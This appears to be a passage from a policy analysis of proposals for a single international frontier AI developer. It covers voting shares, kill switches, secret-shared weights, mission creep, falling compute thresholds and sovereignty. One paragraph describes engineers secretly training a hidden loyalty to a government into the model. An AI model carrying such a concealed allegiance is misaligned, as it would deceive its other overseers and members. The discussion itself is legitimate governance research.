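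Control of chips would give a sole AI developer more immediate power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A body that decided who could buy new chips could limit how much AI a country used, including older models it already had.

Policing the monopoly would also require powers well beyond market power. Inspectors would have to know where large numbers of chips were and what people were doing with them, even in countries that had never bought the monopoly's services. Limiting one kind of training might not be enough. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, or to spend the time finding better ways to train. Inspectors would then have to examine that work too, which is one way a body's powers could grow after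 its founding.

A legal monopoly would be more than a powerful company, because it would make binding rules for people who were not its customers and could seriously penalize governments that disobeyed. But in proposals such as MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, states do most of the enforcing. Without an intelligence explosion, the monopoly could probably impose its decisions on countries that had few chips and depended on its AI. It could not impose them on a host country that had most of the chips on its territory and an army that could seize them.

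### When the four-part test is met

The developer would have breadth once most important work depended on its systems. After an intelligence explosion, that might take months, because the developer could do much of the work itself. With ordinary progress, it would depend on how quickly others adopted the systems, which could take decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, however well the ban worked. Until then, the developer would govern who may build advanced AI and would have only occasional influence over other matters.

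Supremacy is the hardest part to achieve. In the sudden version, the project would need a lead that it could turn into physical power before anyone stole the weights or intervened by force. In the gradual version, the strongest state would have to depend on the developer and be unable to replace it, which is not plausible while nearly three-quarters of the computing power is in the United States. Spreading the chips among several countries would make the strongest state easier to overrule if the others were willing to act together against it, but those countries would then be overruling it rather than the developer doing so.

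To be independent, the developer would need its own data centres, staff and revenue, and AI systems controlled by its officials rather than by any member government. MacAskill's Intelsat design would not be independent at first, because it relies on contracted companies and host countries. Advanced AI could later replace much of what the contractors supply.

Without an intelligence explosion, how long the monopoly lasted would depend on how quickly a member state that left could rebuild. A state that kept its chips, its engineers and a copy of the weights could return to the frontier almost at once. After ten years of an effective ban, it might have neither the chips nor the weights, and its engineers would have spent the decade learning to use systems that only the monopoly knew how to build. After an intelligence explosion, the monopoly might be able to stop any rival from starting, and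 its rule could last as long as its leaders wanted.

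## Who would control the body

If a sole developer of frontier AI became strong enough to govern the world, whoever controlled the developer would govern through it. The political scientist Autumn Lockwood Payton calls voting rules one of the most visible mechanisms of control in international organisations, but a member could also dominate the developer without winning a vote.

Formal control is the right to make decisions through votes and appointments. Physical control is having the data centres and chips on one's own territory. Operational control lies with the staff and contractors who do the work and the security services that guard them. A country with 5 percent of the votes might host most of the chips, and a country that lost every vote might still employ the only engineers who knew how to train the models. Under Intelsat for AGI, the proposal with the most detailed rules, the United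 States could end up with all three.

### Counting the votes

When members vote by share, a member can pass a decision alone if its share is at least the required majority, *q*, and block one if its share is greater than 1 − *q*. When *q* is high, a small share can be enough for a veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that the International Monetary Fund needs 85 percent of the votes to amend its rules, and that only the United States has enough votes to block an amendment alone.

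Intelsat for AGI would give the United States 52% of the equity, the other founders 15%, countries in good standing 10% and later investors 23%. The United States could win ordinary votes and block any decision on its own, but passing major decisions would require two thirds of the vote. In Forethought's draft treaty, major decisions include which company gets the contract, what limits to put on the model specification, when to release a model's weights, which countries are in good standing, and how to amend the treaty.

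It looks as though the United States would always need allies for these decisions. But companies can buy equity and get no votes for it. If companies bought all 23 points, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American share would be

52 / (52 + 15 + 10) = 52/77 ≈ 67.5 percent.

This is just over two thirds. More generally, if companies hold *c* points, the American share of the votes is 52/(100 − *c*), which reaches two thirds when *c* is 22.

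| Who owns the 23 points | Do countries in good standing vote? | Points with votes | American share | Extra points needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Governments | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Half governments, half companies | Yes | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

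The organisation would sell the 23 points in stages, and presumably nobody would vote with unsold equity. The United States would therefore start with two thirds of the votes and fall below that share only after other governments had bought more than one point. This assumes that "two thirds" means two thirds of the votes members can cast. If it means two thirds of all the equity, the United States would always need another 14.7 points.

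Companies are quite likely to buy equity. If a training run cost $1 trillion and investors paid in proportion to their equity, 22% of the equity would cost $220 billion. A few very large companies could raise that more easily than most governments, and most companies of that size are American. MacAskill excludes companies from voting to make the project more legitimate and acceptable to governments. The exclusion also makes it easier for the United States to decide alone.

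It is unclear whether the 10 percent of equity for countries in good standing would carry votes. Board seats go to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, but the countries in good standing would receive this equity without investing. Even if it counted toward a seat, India would get only about 0.9 percent of the total equity, too little to qualify.

If governments bought all 23 points, the United States would need the votes of nearly every other founder to take a major decision, unless later investors supported it. If the eight other founders divided their 15 points in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 points and would be the only one whose refusal did not matter. The draft also invites China to join, and if China bought 15 points, it and the United States could take any major decision without the other founders.

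### The missing rule

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also require the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members. That is six of the nine, so the United States would need five partners however much equity it had, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty leaves this condition out and requires only two thirds of the votes.

The omission may be an oversight. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so without the founders' condition, a United States with 67.5 percent of the votes could rewrite the treaty alone, including the rule about where the data centres must be. It could also declare that a country that criticised it was no longer in good standing, which would cut that country off from all AI-related trade.

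The founders' condition is also weaker than it looks. If the other four Five Eyes countries followed the American lead, the United States would need only one of Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to meet the condition. It would not protect countries outside the founding group unless a founder chose to speak for them.

The European Union uses a similar double test. Most laws need the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. At least four members must vote against a law to block it, so the three largest cannot block one alone.

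### Three ways to share out votes

In Forethought's note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar reject the two simplest voting systems, one country one vote and votes by population, in favour of fixed weights. Among the nine founding countries, the United States would have 11 percent of the votes with one vote each, about 45 percent if votes were weighted by population, and 78 percent (52 of 67 points) under MacAskill's plan.

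One objection to giving each country one vote is that people in small countries would have far more influence than people in large ones. One estimate is that about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The number is nearer 60 among members of the United Nations, but the imbalance remains. The United States also seems unlikely to join on such terms. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, refused to weight its votes, and the United States never joined.

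Their objection to weighting votes by population is more unusual. After AGI, populations might grow very fast through digital citizens, or artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes followed population, whichever country grew fastest could take over. New Zealand, with about five million people, could outvote the United States by running 350 million digital citizens. Counting only biological humans would stop this, but it would leave out the digital citizens, who might have a good claim to be represented.

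Fixed weights avoid both problems but become outdated, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge. This has happened at the IMF, where, according to Forethought's overview, China now has too few votes and the United States too many, and the 85 percent rule blocks the correction. A fixed share of 52 percent might be even harder to change, because its holder could veto any change.

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that the gains from including every country would be fairly small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This is a poor measure of fairness because it treats the exclusion of more than seven billion people as a minor loss, though it may be a reasonable measure of the variety of moral views in a government.

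Of the international bodies founded since the Second World War, around 45 percent use majority voting, 35 percent require unanimity and 20 percent weight their votes. Weighted voting is common in development banks, where votes depend on financial contributions, while security organisations such as NATO tend to require unanimity. An AI monopoly would resemble both kinds of organisation. Unanimity would protect every founder, but one objector could delay an urgent decision to halt a training run. ITER, the international fusion project, combines weighted voting with unanimity. The European Union has 45.6 percent of the votes, and six other members, including the United States, China and Russia, have 9.1 percent each. No member has a majority, and all members must agree on the budget, amendments and new members.

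There may be no good way to allocate control of the body. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) find that all the major voting systems are controversial and unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design one that allows efficient decisions and also protects each member's legitimate interests.

### Data centres, kill switches and split weights

The body's votes would matter only as long as the losing members accepted the results. If the United States lost a vote on whether to deploy a model, it could send soldiers into the data centres on its territory and deploy the model anyway. Putting the site in a small country, such as Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggests, would reduce this risk because the host could not hold out for long against the great powers. But one of those powers could seize the site more easily.

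MacAskill proposes three physical checks against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, the leader of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

Dividing the computing power resembles the 1946 scheme for spreading atomic plants among countries. After an American seizure, each side would have half. If the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of about 3.7 a year, they double in size in

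log 2 / log 3.7 ≈ 0.53 years.

Losing half the chips would thus set the United States back by about six months. The other founders might be worse off. If eight countries each had an eighth of the remaining half and did not pool their chips, each would be about 19 months behind the United States. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, could also take over commercial data centres, so the balance would hold only if the project owned most of the advanced chips in the country.

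Kill switches could make a seized site useless, depending on how they worked. If the chips ran until they received an order to stop, the soldiers could cut the cables before the order arrived. It would be safer to have the chips stop unless they regularly received new permission codes from the other founders. Cutting the cables would then shut the site down, and the United States would have to bypass the hardware controls before it could use the chips.

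This design would give each founder a veto over the project's daily operation. If each of nine kill switches had a 1 percent chance a year of being triggered by error, blackmail or hacking, the chance of at least one being triggered would be about 9 percent a year (1 − 0.99⁹). Hospitals and power grids might depend on the project's AI by then. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce the risk of an accident but make the switches slower to use. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to accept kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, but this would leave the United States with its own chips.

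The third check uses cryptography. The project would encrypt the weights so that nobody could read them unless at least six of the nine founders agreed. One standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, does this by dividing up the key. It makes the key, *s*, the first term of a polynomial whose other terms are random,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

and gives the first founder the value f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any six values are enough to work out the whole polynomial and therefore the key. With the right kind of arithmetic, five values reveal nothing about it. If soldiers seized a storage site, they would find only encrypted weights, and the American share of the key would not open them.

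But a model has to be decrypted to run. If it runs in American data centres, the chips there must work with the actual weights, and anyone with enough control of those machines could copy the weights without asking the other founders. Chips that decrypted the weights internally and never released them would make copying harder, but the founders would then have to trust the chips' designer, which today would probably be an American company. MacAskill qualifies this part of the plan with "if technically feasible".

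A copy of the weights would also get around the other two checks. Kill switches stop specific chips, so they would not affect a copy running on other chips. Spreading data centres among countries creates more places where someone could take the weights. Even without a copy, the contractors' engineers would know how they had trained the model, and with half the chips they could train a similar one. Splitting the weights might therefore delay the United States only by the length of a new training run.

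### Staff, contractors and security services

The companies that MacAskill suggests as contractors are all American or American-owned. Choosing the contractor is a major decision, but the United States could supervise most of its work without other countries' votes. Forethought acknowledges that other countries would have meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions, and that the United States would "call the shots day to day".

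Whoever runs the project day to day can determine the outcome of larger decisions, because they choose which experiments to do first and which test results to show the board.

The project would also need protection from foreign spies, and American intelligence agencies are the obvious candidates to provide it. They would vet the staff and monitor the networks, which could give them opportunities to copy the weights. They might also persuade a few engineers to train a hidden loyalty to the American government into the model. The draft treaty includes limits on the model specification that are meant to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But the other founders could not tell from the specification how the engineers had trained the model, so they would need their own engineers inside the project with enough access to check.

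### How the United States lost control of Intelsat

The United States initially had strong formal and operational control over the original Intelsat. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to building a global satellite network, partly to win a quick victory in the space race. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with 15 directors, three of them appointed by the president. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement that founded Intelsat.

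The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) initially gave the United States 61 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. New members would reduce everyone's share, but together they could hold no more than 17 percent. The American share could therefore not fall below about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83).

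Fourteen kinds of important decision needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay the network but not stop it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

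The United States could not make these decisions alone, whatever its share, because the extra 12.5 points came on top of the largest vote. The same rule would close the gap in MacAskill's draft. If companies owned all 23 points for sale, the United States would need 12.5 of the remaining 25, or half of everyone else's votes.

Comsat had operational control of Intelsat. As manager, it drew up budgets, recommended which satellites to build, evaluated bids and chose the contractors, though the members had to approve any contract above $500,000. Comsat (1969) reports awarding the contract for the Intelsat IV satellites to Hughes, an American company. COMARA (2025), an association of former Comsat employees, recalls that Intelsat bought satellites from Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace, all American, from the late 1960s into the 1980s. Under the agreement, Comsat was to spread contracts among members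 in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. Foreign bids often could not compete because American companies were so far ahead technically.

The other members had some protection. They could nominate technicians to help assess designs, and within the satellite system they could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. A sole AI developer could also let members nominate technicians, but it could hardly share its inventions so widely while trying to keep its methods secret.

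The interim agreement also required the members to negotiate a permanent one. Talks began in Washington in February 1969, and the new treaty took effect four years later. Under the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), votes on the board were based on each member's use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent. Substantive decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors. Under the second option, the board could overrule the United States if fewer than three other governors sided with it. Comsat also lost its role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979. By 1996 it held only 19 percent of Intelsat, though this was still the largest share, according to GAO (1996), the audit office of the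 US Congress.

The United States had expected to lose influence. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, the United States accepted this in return for a quick agreement and control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and to agree on radio frequencies in a body where each country had one vote. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink.

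The United States had power over Intelsat through its market as well as its votes. Governments had originally protected Intelsat from competition, but by the 1980s private companies could compete with it (GAO 2005). In 1999 a US Senate bill proposed to deny Intelsat direct access to the American market until it privatised. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The United States held about a fifth of it by then, but the American market was too valuable for Intelsat to ignore.

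### Why an AI body might drift the other way

Intelsat spread power partly because its members' shares followed their use of the system. As other countries made more international calls, their shares rose and the American share fell, without anyone having to negotiate away votes. Intelsat for AGI would fix the American share at 52 percent.

Technology also helped the other members of Intelsat. Europe learned to build satellites, regional networks appeared in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. A monopoly on frontier AI would forbid the equivalent of those regional networks. If AI did most AI research, the country with operational control could increase its lead over the other members as well as outsiders. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for a quick agreement if American dominance grew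 over time.

For now, other countries have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites. The United States depends on ASML's machines and on chips from Taiwan, and it employs many foreign researchers. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. But their bargaining power might not last. The United States would need its partners less once it owned enough chips or could make them at home, and AGI could replace the foreign researchers.

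The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, like the 1964 agreement. Members would have to settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States entered the 1969 talks expecting its lead to shrink, but five years after AGI it might be stronger than ever. The other founders would probably get better terms before the first large training run, while the project still needed their chips and machines.

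## How a development body could acquire wider powers

The founders of a sole AI developer could agree to give it narrow powers and still find, ten years later, that it was doing much more than they had intended. This is mission creep, the growth of an organisation's tasks and powers beyond those it had at its founding. It usually happens in steps too small for anyone to treat as a change of purpose.

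Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, now work on climate change because it affects economies, although the IMF's governing treaty does not mention it. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) quotes an American Treasury official who complained in 2023 that the IMF "should not be experts on climate issues". A former senior IMF official told Liu that the mandate had stayed the same, but people's views of what was important to the economy had changed.

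In mission creep, officials take on new powers within a plausible reading of the rules, and members approve, fail to notice or cannot agree to object. Using a power that members granted at the founding is not mission creep, even if the effects are large. For example, MacAskill's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI lets the organisation change its own compute threshold, so lowering it would not count. Mission creep also excludes cases where members knowingly assign a new task, for instance by amending the treaty, and open usurpation, where officials or a powerful member take a power that the rules plainly deny them.

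### Why international bodies grow

The political scientist Ernst Haas developed the idea of spillover in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), his study of the European Coal and Steel Community. When governments put one industry under common rules, they create problems that they can solve only by extending the rules to neighbouring industries. For example, free trade in coal means little if each national railway charges more to carry foreign coal, so governments that want free trade have a reason to regulate rail charges. Businesses and trade unions also learn to take their demands to the new body, and some begin to want it to do more.

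Other explanations start with the staff. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, observe that many organisations stray from the goals theorists ascribe to them. Drawing on Weber's account of bureaucracy, they argue that officials have power because they make rules and decide how to classify things. The UN refugee agency, for instance, helps decide who counts as a refugee. An AI body's staff would decide what counted as "frontier" or "dangerous", and each new category would bring more people under their rules.

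Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney's *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006) treats member states as principals and the organization as their agent. The organization has slack, meaning room to act in ways its members would not have chosen, because it knows more than they do about its own work and they often disagree about what they want. If members need two thirds of the votes to overturn a staff action, the action stands as long as members with more than a third of the votes prefer the new arrangement to the old one. With 52 percent of the votes in Intelsat for AGI, the United States could by itself protect any such expansion of the staff's powers.

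Liu tested some of these ideas with 630,500 job advertisements that 234 international organisations published between 2007 and 2024. The advertisements show what the staff do, which may differ from what the charters require. Liu finds that organisations founded for other purposes moved into climate change and AI only when their most important member state made the subject a priority. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, organisations that the United States dominated did less on climate. Interviews with 14 staff members suggest that senior officials usually start the expansion themselves, hoping to keep the leading state's money and attention.

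If an AI body followed this pattern, mission creep would give it more to do without making it independent of its strongest member. However, job advertisements only show what staff work on, and hiring a climate economist does not give the IMF new authority over anyone. The officials Liu describes also depend on governments for their budgets and careers. A sole AI developer with its own profits, whose AI systems did most of the work, might not depend on anyone in this way.

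### The doctrine of implied powers

International law gives growing organisations some help. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator. The General Assembly asked whether the United Nations could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its agents, including on the victim's behalf. The Charter did not mention this power.

The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) concluded that the UN could bring claims for injuries to its staff, although its charter did not mention such a power. The court said an organisation has the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties", even if its charter does not list them. The UN had to send people into dangerous places, and they could work independently only if they did not have to rely on their own governments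 for protection. The court also held that an organisation's rights and duties depend on its purposes as set out or implied in its founding documents "and developed in practice". Officials can therefore strengthen their legal claim to a power by using it for years without objection.

In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, the American judge denied that there was any implied power to draw on. He thought that implied powers should come from the powers a charter expressly grants, not from an organisation's general aims. The difference would matter for an AI body whose treaty gave it the duty to prevent dangerous AI training anywhere. Under the majority's test, its lawyers could argue that it had an implied power to track the world's chips, because it could not fulfil that duty without knowing where they were. On Hackworth's view, it could track chips only if it had to do so to use a power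 the treaty expressly gave it.

The doctrine of implied powers has limits. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to advise the World Health Organization on whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because the question fell outside the organisation's work, even though nuclear war would affect health. An implied power also cannot override an express prohibition, so a list of things the development body must never do would restrain it more than a narrow statement of its purpose.

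### Falling thresholds

The most predictable pressure on an AI body would come from more efficient algorithms. If the computation required for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold that starts at *T*₀ must fall after *t* years to

*T* = *T*₀ / *g*ᵗ

to keep forbidding the same capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate of about 3 for *g*. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates ranging from 3 to 60.

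A training run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The table shows how soon two of the proposed thresholds would have to fall to 10²² FLOP. The middle rate is only an illustration.

| Yearly fall in computation required | From 10²⁷ FLOP (Intelsat for AGI) | From 10²⁴ FLOP (MAGIC) |
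|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 5 years | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 years | 1.1 years |

A rule that at first affected a few very rich companies would then cover small businesses and university departments, even though nobody had changed its purpose.

Developers can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. The *International Agreement* therefore has a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

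Members might have little chance to refuse a lower threshold. MacAskill's draft does not list changes to the threshold among the major decisions, so the United States could make or block them alone. The European Commission already has a similar power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, and recommends that regulators be able to act this quickly. Many of the small developers affected by a lower threshold would be in countries with almost no votes.

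### From chip inspections to security

As the forbidden runs become smaller, they become easier to hide, so inspectors have to look in more places. The *International Agreement* would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Governments would update a register of these chips every 90 days, and an international technical body would have to approve every transfer. But the paper estimates that the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks threefold each year. At that rate, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, or in eight months at the fastest rate in the table. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. The paper says they probably couldn't be monitored and that it would be wrong to try.

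To avoid this, they would restrict the research that makes algorithms more efficient. Barnett, a co-author, suggests that inspectors could track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He also considers asking internet providers to look for data traffic that might come from a training run spread over many small sites. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected inspection partly because it would have required monitoring scientists in this way.

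Governments could refuse these inspections more easily than they could refuse a lower threshold, because the chips and the scientists are on their territory. They would be most likely to refuse at military data centres. But a government that kept inspectors out would look as if it had something to hide, and its rivals might then keep inspectors out too.

Control over training might lead to control over use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. If someone stole the monopoly's best model, a ban on large training runs would not contain it. Some models also become more capable when they use more computation to work on each question, and a limit on training does not cover that computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that better algorithms will make such use harder to recognise from the amount of computation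 alone. Inspectors would have to check which models people were running, or what they were using them for.

MacAskill's draft already lets the project decide by a two-thirds vote when to release its own models. Deciding what everyone else may run on their own chips would be a much larger power, and the body could acquire it gradually by attaching safety conditions to access to its models. The body's staff would need views on medicine and finance to judge whether a hospital or a bank was using AI safely. The IMF has had a similar problem of scope in economics, on which Liu quotes an Australian Treasury paper: "The challenge is knowing when to stop". Companies and national regulators could object to such conditions, but a customer with no other supplier of frontier AI would find it hard to refuse them.

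Dividing the profits would create another pressure toward wider powers. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how MAGIC would share its gains fairly, while MacAskill's draft fixes most of the shares in advance. But the draft also promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", and somebody would have to decide what was fair. If the project's profits reached 10 percent of world output, or about $11 trillion a year, the tenth that MacAskill sets aside for countries in good standing would be $1.1 trillion, roughly five times what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. Governments that depended on this money for schools and pensions would be careful not to offend the project. Its board might be tempted to add conditions on how they spent it, as lenders often do. Members with more than a third of the votes could block a new condition that counted as a major decision,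 but most of the recipients would have far fewer.

The body would probably take on security tasks last, although it would need guards and defences against hackers from the beginning. To protect its monopoly, it would also want to know about secret projects elsewhere. Brundage suggests that his coalition could analyse public information for signs of rogue projects and provide some of its technology to intelligence services. He is unsure about military work, but considers letting the coalition develop defensive systems and spread them around the world. A body with these roles would need only a fairly small extension of its powers to help members disable a forbidden data centre.

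The strongest military powers could refuse to join or fund security tasks. The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping, but the UN sent forces to Egypt in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the costs of these forces were legitimate UN expenses. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay for the Congo force, and the UN fell into a financial crisis. An AI developer that paid for its own security from its profits would be much harder to stop this way.

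### The Coal and Steel Community and CERN

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best-known case of an organization that began with a narrow remit and grew. In 1957, five years after it began work, its six members signed treaties to create a common market and an atomic energy community called Euratom. The three communities merged their main institutions in 1967 and later became part of the European Union, which now makes law on subjects from farming to data protection.

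This fits Haas's theory only partly. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed the Community, had called it "a first step in the federation of Europe", so some of its founders had hoped for growth from the start. Governments negotiated each new treaty and national parliaments ratified it, so most of the growth was deliberate. Member states could also refuse, as when the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army in 1954. In 1965, when the common market's Commission proposed giving the Community its own revenue, France boycotted ministers' meetings for about seven months. By 1975 Haas himself was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent.

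Some of the growth was closer to mission creep. The European common market treaty let governments acting unanimously take measures towards its aims even where it gave no specific power to do so. Governments used this clause to pass environmental laws in the 1970s, although the treaty did not cover the environment until 1987. The Community's court also interpreted the treaties broadly.

Euratom is a counterexample, because it has never come to govern energy policy despite having extraordinary powers on paper. Its treaty makes it the legal owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear industries. But companies that lawfully hold this material may use it freely, and the large members preferred to run their own nuclear programmes.

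CERN grew enormously without changing its purpose. Its convention limits it to fundamental research, forbids it to work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. According to Science Business, the treaty also gives it stable funding for decades at a time, so its managers have less need to seek new tasks to justify its budget. CERN also passed up a good opportunity to expand. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, but CERN released the software to the public in 1993 and by the end of 1994 had decided to leave further development to others, while it put its money into a new particle accelerator.

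CERN's founders had also left out the work that could have made it powerful. In an informal history that he calls close to propaganda, Seifert argues that the United States supported a laboratory without test reactors partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. Whatever the motives, CERN did not produce anything its members needed to run their economies or armies.

The most important difference is that the Coal and Steel Community made rules for others, while CERN mostly makes decisions about its own machines. Steel companies had to follow the High Authority's decisions, so they had reasons to lobby it, and its decisions also affected railways, wages and other fuels. A sole AI developer would be more like the Coal and Steel Community, because its ban on rival development would apply to outsiders and its product would affect almost every industry. It would also keep its work secret,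 whereas CERN has a duty to share its results.

### Keeping the body's powers narrow

A treaty could copy CERN's approach and list what the body must not do, such as developing weapons or setting conditions on how governments spend their money. This would make it harder to expand the body's mission by reinterpreting the treaty, but it would help less if members wanted to change the list or if officials could argue that a forbidden task was part of preventing dangerous AI.

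In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests limiting the monopoly to training that both exceeds the compute threshold and aims at AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could build other large models, and governments would subsidise helpful ones, such as systems for forecasting or negotiating agreements. Outsiders would then have less reason to race or to resent the project.

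It may be impossible to separate the permitted models from the forbidden ones, and MacAskill says he is uncertain whether his idea is technically feasible. One reader asked him how anyone could clearly distinguish AI that does AI research from other AI. Government institutes already test for AI research abilities, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), but detecting an ability does not give developers a way to leave it out. Most AI research involves programming, which is also one of the most valuable commercial uses of AI. MacAskill acknowledges the risk that a model excellent at ordinary programming may need only a little fine-tuning to become good at AI research.

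MacAskill argues that the rule could be enforced without being precise, just as fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. But courts and prosecutors decide what counts as fraud, whereas the monopoly's officials would probably decide whether their own competitors had broken the rule. MacAskill also suggests that companies might have to employ some of the project's supervisors. His monopoly would cover fewer models than MAGIC's but could be more involved in the daily work of the companies that built the rest.

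Brundage would limit his coalition to the most capable systems and leave to private companies any task they could do better. He recognises that people could fine-tune even a safe model to cause harm after its release. The coalition could respond by requiring content filters and monitoring wherever people used its models, but he warns that this might become "very paternalistic, authoritarian". He prefers to narrow the coalition's scope as much as possible and to invest in making society more resilient. He also wants people to discuss, before the coalition starts, how they would wind it down if it failed, whereas some others would give it an end date. These preferences are sensible, but he proposes no rule to stop a later board from ignoring them.

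### Why some growth may be necessary

A body that could never extend its powers would soon fail to enforce its original ban. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the threshold stays at 10²⁷ FLOP, after five years a lawful run could achieve what would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start (10²⁷ × 3⁵). A stricter initial limit on computation would not avoid the problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms, and that governments would probably need other legal measures as well.

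Whether the threshold has to keep falling depends on what makes AI dangerous. Brundage distinguishes relative from absolute capability. If the main danger is that a rival will overtake the project, outsiders can safely reach last year's frontier as long as the project stays well ahead, so the threshold could stay the same or even rise. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, for instance because it lets a small group design a biological weapon, the threshold must fall as that level becomes easier to reach. Brundage thinks relative capability will always matter but finds it hard to rule out that absolute capability matters too. Most supporters of a monopoly worry about both dangers, and the second gives them a strong reason to accept growth in the body's powers.

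Expanding a development body's powers would itself be risky. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development, and could do more harm than good. Barnett would prefer that nobody train catastrophically dangerous models, because once one exists, inspectors may have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it. If so, a monopoly that kept building more capable systems might itself create the models that justified wider surveillance.

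The *International Agreement* proposes a way to make quick changes without giving officials permanent new powers. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and the United States and China, as the council's first members, would each have a veto. A sole developer could adopt the same rule, but a simple majority vote would be a weak check in MacAskill's design, where the United States has a majority by itself. Also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree would make it harder for one government to extend the body's powers in its own interest.

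## The sovereignty objection

A sole AI developer could get its powers only from states, and many governments refuse to hand over even the right to decide who builds frontier AI, usually on grounds of sovereignty. Sovereignty can be legal, practical or democratic, and a state that renounced frontier AI would give up different amounts of each.

### What a state would give up

Legal sovereignty is a state's right to have the final say within its borders, subject only to rules it has accepted. The UN Charter is based on the "sovereign equality" of its members, so in law Tuvalu is as sovereign as China. Practical sovereignty is a state's ability to control what happens, by enforcing laws, defending territory and resisting foreign pressure. Democratic sovereignty is a people's ability to choose and remove their rulers, and so change the rules they live under.

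A country can have some kinds of sovereignty without others. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations in the 1990s even though it had no working central government. Taiwan has an army and free elections, but few states recognise it. Saudi Arabia has legal and practical sovereignty, but its citizens cannot vote out the king.

A state that only promised not to develop frontier AI would lose little legal sovereignty. It would lose more if the treaty let others change the terms later without its consent, as MacAskill's draft does with the compute threshold. The practical loss would depend on what the state already had. The United States would give up sole authority over the world's leading AI industry, while Togo would give up almost nothing it has today.

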